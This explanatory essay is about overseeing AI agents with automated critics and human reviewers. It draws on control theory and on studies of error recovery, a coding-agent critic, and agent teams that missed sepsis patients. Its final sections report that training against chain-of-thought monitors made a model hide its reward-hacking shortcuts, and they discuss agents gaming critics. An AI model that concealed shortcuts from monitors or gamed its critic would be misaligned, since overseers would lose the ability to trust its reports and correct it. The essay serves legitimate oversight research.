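The agents fixed 725 of the errors (52%) without help. They fixed 55% on a set of tasks that included office programs as well as browsers, and 33% on a second set that used only websites. Different models performed the two sets, so the tasks may not explain the difference. On the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%.

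The median recovery took two steps on the first set and three on the second, though the slowest took 78. In 172 cases the agent recovered without showing any sign that it had noticed the error, so a critic can't require the agent to admit an error before judging that it is back on track.

The case for interrupting grows stronger the longer an error lasts. Suppose an agent will eventually recover from 55 of 100 errors, and at least half of those recoveries come within two steps. After two steps, at most about 27 recoveries are still to come among the 73 remaining errors, so the chance of recovery has fallen from 55% to 38% or less. A critic that interrupts immediately makes 55 unnecessary interruptions. Waiting two steps avoids at least half of them but gives the 45 lasting errors two more steps to do damage.

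Duan and colleagues did not run any interventions, so they could not measure the harm from intervening early or late. They tested whether a program could predict, from the last five steps, which errors would persist. Their best method was right about 77% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 63% for always predicting a recovery. The published percentages imply that this test included only 63 errors, 23 of which the agent never fixed. The method caught about 15 of those 23 and raised six or seven false alarms. It was also given the point where each error began, which a critic in a live run would have to find.

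Letting agents recover from an error may also help them fix later ones. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the first recovery teaches the agent something it can reuse. However, an agent that can fix a certain type of error once can probably fix it again without having learned anything, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

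Fixing only some of the errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none. A critic therefore has to find the error that will persist and make sure the agent removes it.

### Following a criticism until the fault is gone

Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, built a critic for coding agents that follows up on its own advice. It keeps each criticism as a note, which contains one fault, the current advice, and a fixed test for when the fault is gone. The procedure is as follows:

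1. The critic reviews the run every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also reviews when the agent seems stuck, for example after three failed commands in a row, and when the agent tries to finish.
2. It either lets the agent continue or proposes one note, citing evidence from the run.
3. Fixed rules discard notes that repeat recent advice or refer to hidden tests. A separate call to the critic model then accepts or rejects the note.
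4. The agent receives an accepted note as a single message. Later reviews record separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the fault is gone.
5. Another audit closes the note only if the agent's visible edits or test results meet the fixed test.

Only one note can be open at a time. The critic may change its advice while a note is open, but not the test.

One of the paper's cases shows why the follow-up matters. For an email program, an agent had to write a function that returns a built-in mailbox's own ID, or the word "custom" for a folder the user created. The agent's code compared the ID with the mailboxes' names instead of their IDs, so it could never recognize a built-in mailbox. The critic opened a note giving "0" as an input on which the function would fail. The agent corrected the code but then tested a separate copy of the logic. The critic updated the note to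 require a call to the function itself, and closed the note only when the output was right. The agent solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without a critic.

The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved, averaged over three runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and the other two benchmarks consist of changes to large programs.

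| Setup | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Best rival critic | 71.9% | 78.7% | 39.5% |
| Opera without the two audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

Opera beats the best rival by 0.6 to 1.9 points, well within the variation between runs. Its gain over using no critic is more convincing, at least on the first and third benchmarks. Removing the audits eliminated about two thirds of that gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE, so a critic's unfiltered comments seem to do a good deal of harm.

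Some of the gain may come from involving a second, stronger model. But Qwen3.8-27B still gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE when it served as its own critic. Mei and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't control for compute, so independent attempts using the same amount of compute might have done as well.

All six case studies in the paper end in success. The closest to a failure is an illustration in which the agent adds the safeguard the critic suggested but the required test still fails. A critic that only checked whether the agent had followed its advice would have closed the note. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the four agents, edited its code soon after a note about as often as Muse Glimmer-30B did. But it resolved only about half of its notes about misread requirements and faulty logic, while Muse Glimmer-30B eventually resolved most of its faults. Notes about a misread error message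 were the least useful. For three of the four agents, tasks that began with such a note had slightly worse results than would be expected without a critic.

Mei and colleagues also counted rescues, where the agent solved a task it had never solved alone, and regressions, where it failed one it had always solved. The stronger agents had more of both. They acted on feedback more readily, which helps when the critic is right and hurts when it is wrong. As with correction and corruption rates, the balance between rescues and regressions may change when a team upgrades its agent.

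### A fast loop inside a slower one

An agent that notices and repairs its own errors is already a feedback loop, and the critic adds a second loop around it. Engineers build many machines this way. In a ship's autopilot, an inner loop moves the rudder to the requested angle and an outer loop chooses the angle that will correct the ship's course. Engineers usually design the inner loop to nearly settle before the outer loop makes another correction, which they call separation of time scales.

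The word-count example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a document is 100 words short, and in each step the reviser makes 30% of the changes still outstanding. A patient reviewer asks for 100 words and checks back after ten steps, when the reviser has added 97. An impatient reviewer checks after every step and adds whatever is still missing to the request. After one step the document has gained 30 words, so the reviewer asks for another 70 on top of the original 100. The total gain then goes

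30, 72, 110, 133, 140, 132, 117, 102, 90, 85.

After ten steps, the impatient reviewer has a worse document than the patient one, and at one point that document was 40 words too long. The impatient reviewer caused both problems by treating unfinished work as an error, even though the reviser had done nothing wrong.

Opera avoids most of this by allowing only one open note and telling the critic to update it rather than add another. Its five-turn interval also seems sensible given the median recovery of two or three steps that Duan and colleagues found, although the two studies used different tasks and models. Early reviews after repeated failures don't break the rule, because an agent that has run the same failing command three times is not about to settle.

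### What the critic can see

The outer loop needs measurements that are independent of the agent. Opera's critic can't run commands or open files, and reads only the messages the agent sends to its model. It sees the 30 newest messages in full, except for long ones, where it sees only the beginning and end. It can ask the agent to run a test and then read the result, as it did in the email case, but it can't detect damage that never appears in those messages. If an agent issues refunds, the overseer should read the payment records rather than the agent's report of them.

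Even with a good sensor, an agent can do damage between reviews. Limiting its rate of action keeps that damage small, whether or not anybody knows why the agent went wrong. Suppose an agent starts issuing refunds to the wrong customers, and each hourly review has a 50% chance of catching the fault, so that it lasts two hours on average. With a limit of 10 refunds an hour, the company has to recover 20 refunds, compared with 400 if the limit is 200 an hour.

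The designer must also decide what happens when the critic fails. If Opera's critic times out or returns an unreadable reply, the agent carries on without it. This suits a critic meant to help the agent, since its failure shouldn't stop the work. It would be a poor choice for a critic that guards a payment system, where the safe default is to hold the payment until the critic works again.

Holding every action isn't always safe either. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, customers may be unable to log in. The safe state then has to be one the system can return to, such as the old database, and someone has to prepare it before the agent starts.

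### People as the slowest part of the loop

A person can serve as the outermost loop, but only for a limited number of cases a day. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 patches a day, and that patches arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average time from submission to verdict as

1/(capacity − arrivals).

The delay is a fifth of a day at 5 patches a day, a full day at 9, and ten days at 9.9. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. Doubling the number of patches therefore uses up all the spare capacity of a team whose reviewers work at half their capacity, even though such a team seems to have plenty of room.

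Suppose a firm's developers double their output with AI tools, and the share of pull requests that the firm later reverts does not rise. This would be only partly reassuring, because a firm reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo it. The share could stay flat because reviewers kept up, or because they began approving patches after a quick glance.

A long queue also adds delay. By the time a verdict arrives, the agent may have built a day's work on the patch, and the comments may refer to code that no longer exists. OpenAI's Codex team made human review optional, which removes both the queue and the human check.

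It is better to let an automatic critic choose which cases the reviewer examines. How readily the critic should flag actions depends on how many the agent takes. In an invented example, 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the reviewer can examine 10 actions a day. A sensitive critic flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, while a selective critic flags 75% and 2%. If the critic flags more than 10 actions in a day, the reviewer examines 10 of them at random.

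| Actions a day | Critic | Flags a day | Harmful actions the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Sensitive | 11.7 | 1.5 of 2 |
| 200 | Selective | 5.5 | 1.5 of 2 |
| 400 | Sensitive | 23.4 | 1.5 of 4 |
| 400 | Selective | 10.9 | 2.7 of 4 |

At 200 actions a day, the two critics do equally well, although the sensitive one takes up all of the reviewer's time. At 400, the selective critic catches nearly twice as much as the sensitive one, so a critic that looks better on its own can do worse when a person does the final review.

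### Actions that nobody can undo

Stability describes a loop's long-run behavior, so a stable loop may make a large error at first, as long as later corrections remove it. But later corrections cannot recall an email sent to the wrong recipient or restore a deleted database that had no backup. The advice to wait and see whether an agent recovers therefore applies only to errors that it could still repair after the wait.

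Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand. Write q for the probability that the action is harmful, m for the check's miss rate, H for the cost of the harm, and r for the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

q(1 − m)H > r.

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and a human review costs $5 and catches 80% of harmful actions. If a harmful action costs $50,000, review prevents an average of $40 in losses per action. If someone can reverse the harm for $20, review prevents less than two cents. A rule based only on how likely the agent is to be wrong would require review in both cases or in neither.

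Making an action reversible often takes less work than checking it. A mail system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and an agent can work on a copy of a database that a person later swaps in. This gives the slower loops time to act, but it works only if someone looks during that time, which again depends on the length of the queue.

### When nobody has settled the goal

The user sets a thermostat's target temperature, but agents sometimes receive conflicting goals, and the critic can't resolve the conflict by measuring more carefully.

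Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built such a conflict into a medical task. Agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to no more than $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the detection goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Meeting the cost goal meant treating no more than 14, which would catch at most half the cases.

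A single agent resolved this conflict in favor of the patients more often than a team did. The team consisted of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder wrote one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team's share was 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

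Adding critics did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. In each setup, a coder had to keep revising until the reviewer approved. Repeating all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are slower to help when others are present. The table compares several setups with the plain team across all five models. The last column is the share of the gain that disappears after controlling for whether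 any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Setup | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. With two of the models, having a lead alone gave uneven results, and adding a written safety specification made the improvement more consistent. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious, since it didn't increase testing.

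A reviewer could find a fault and ask one coder to change one part, while the lead could measure the error of the whole program and correct it. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system and fix any problem they saw did not work either, so it seems to matter that this responsibility belongs to one agent.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have affected what it labeled as diffusion of responsibility, although it had to quote evidence. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic.

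The study also takes the single agent's choice as its target, and its score rewards only caution. A program that treated all 100 patients would catch every case of sepsis, but at four times the budget. The hospital should be the one to decide whether to accept $1,445 per patient or a lower detection rate. A loop that kept revising until it met both goals would run until its own budget ran out, or settle on a compromise that nobody had approved. It would be more useful to send the calculation showing that the goals conflict to someone with the authority to change one of them.

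### Training against the monitor

Unlike a room measured by a thermometer, an agent can respond to a critic's verdicts by changing how it presents its work, including by hiding flaws. The clearest evidence for this comes from training.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read that reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a test in which GPT-4o checked a coding agent for reward hacking during a training run. GPT-4o was much better at detecting it when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

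That advantage shrinks if training rewards the model for harmless-looking reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was now hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

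If the rise in suspicious features reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left out 46, up from 11. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. This is a worse form of the biased sensor from the earlier sections, because the correction itself created the bias.

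This result is about training, which changes the model. A comment within one task changes only the text the model reads, and its influence normally ends with the task. The Google run therefore doesn't show that an agent will start to conceal things because a critic objected to its last step. A capable agent could still use a critic's comments to get past the critic without fixing the fault. Opera sends the agent the test for closing each note, which would help an agent trying to do that as well as one trying to fix the fault. Nothing in the paper's case studies suggests that the agents used the tests to avoid fixing faults.

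However, criticism from single tasks can become training data if a team later trains a model on its logs. Mei and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, rewriting the critic's diagnoses as the model's own reasoning. The share of tasks the model solved without a critic rose from 29% to 39% in programs it had not trained on. They kept runs that had solved the task, so the critic's approval did not decide which runs the model learned from. Keeping the runs in which the critic did not object would have favored runs where the model took a shortcut and left it out of its reasoning.

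In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator thezvi turns this into a rule that training should use only the model's output, never the method used to detect misbehavior. Following the rule means giving up a signal that could reduce shortcuts in the short term, but Google's figures suggest that the reduction may be largely an illusion.

### How far existing control theory covers responsive agents

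Control theory and game theory already address part of the problem of overseeing an agent that can respond to its critic. Adaptive controllers deal with plants whose behavior changes, and game theory deals with opponents who respond to being watched.

When overseeing such an agent, the counterpart of adaptation is to keep measuring the critic's miss rate on fresh, labeled cases. This works if the agent changes for reasons unrelated to the critic, such as a new model version. It can fail if the agent behaves differently on the labeled cases, because the data then describe a different plant from the one the loop is controlling. The labeled cases therefore have to look like ordinary ones to the agent.

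Game theory includes the agent's response in the calculation. Suppose a shortcut gains an agent g if nobody catches it and costs it L if somebody does. The overseer checks a share a of its actions, and each check detects a shortcut with probability d. The shortcut pays on average unless

ad > g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 9, the chance of being caught must exceed 10%. If each check detects 89% of shortcuts, the overseer needs to check about 11% of actions at random. If each check detects only 64%, the overseer needs to check about 16%. These detection rates are from the start and end of the Google run. The agent doesn't need to calculate any of this, because training tends to reinforce whatever gets more reward on average.

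The same inequality explains the direction of Google's result. A penalty that responds only to what the model writes has a detection rate of zero for a shortcut the model doesn't mention, so no value of a or L makes that shortcut unprofitable. A larger penalty only increases its advantage over a shortcut the model does mention. Detecting shortcuts in the work itself, for example with hidden tests, removes the advantage of not mentioning them.

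The calculation requires a list of the agent's options and their payoffs. A factory inspector can write a reasonable list, because there are a limited number of ways to discharge waste. A language model can omit a fact, reword it, move the work to another agent or do something that nobody has considered, and its payoffs are whatever training instilled. Some methods in control theory avoid the list by assuming the worst possible disturbance, but they require a limit on its size, and nobody can yet state such a limit for text. Game theory could have predicted the silent shortcut once somebody had thought of it, but it offers no procedure for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.
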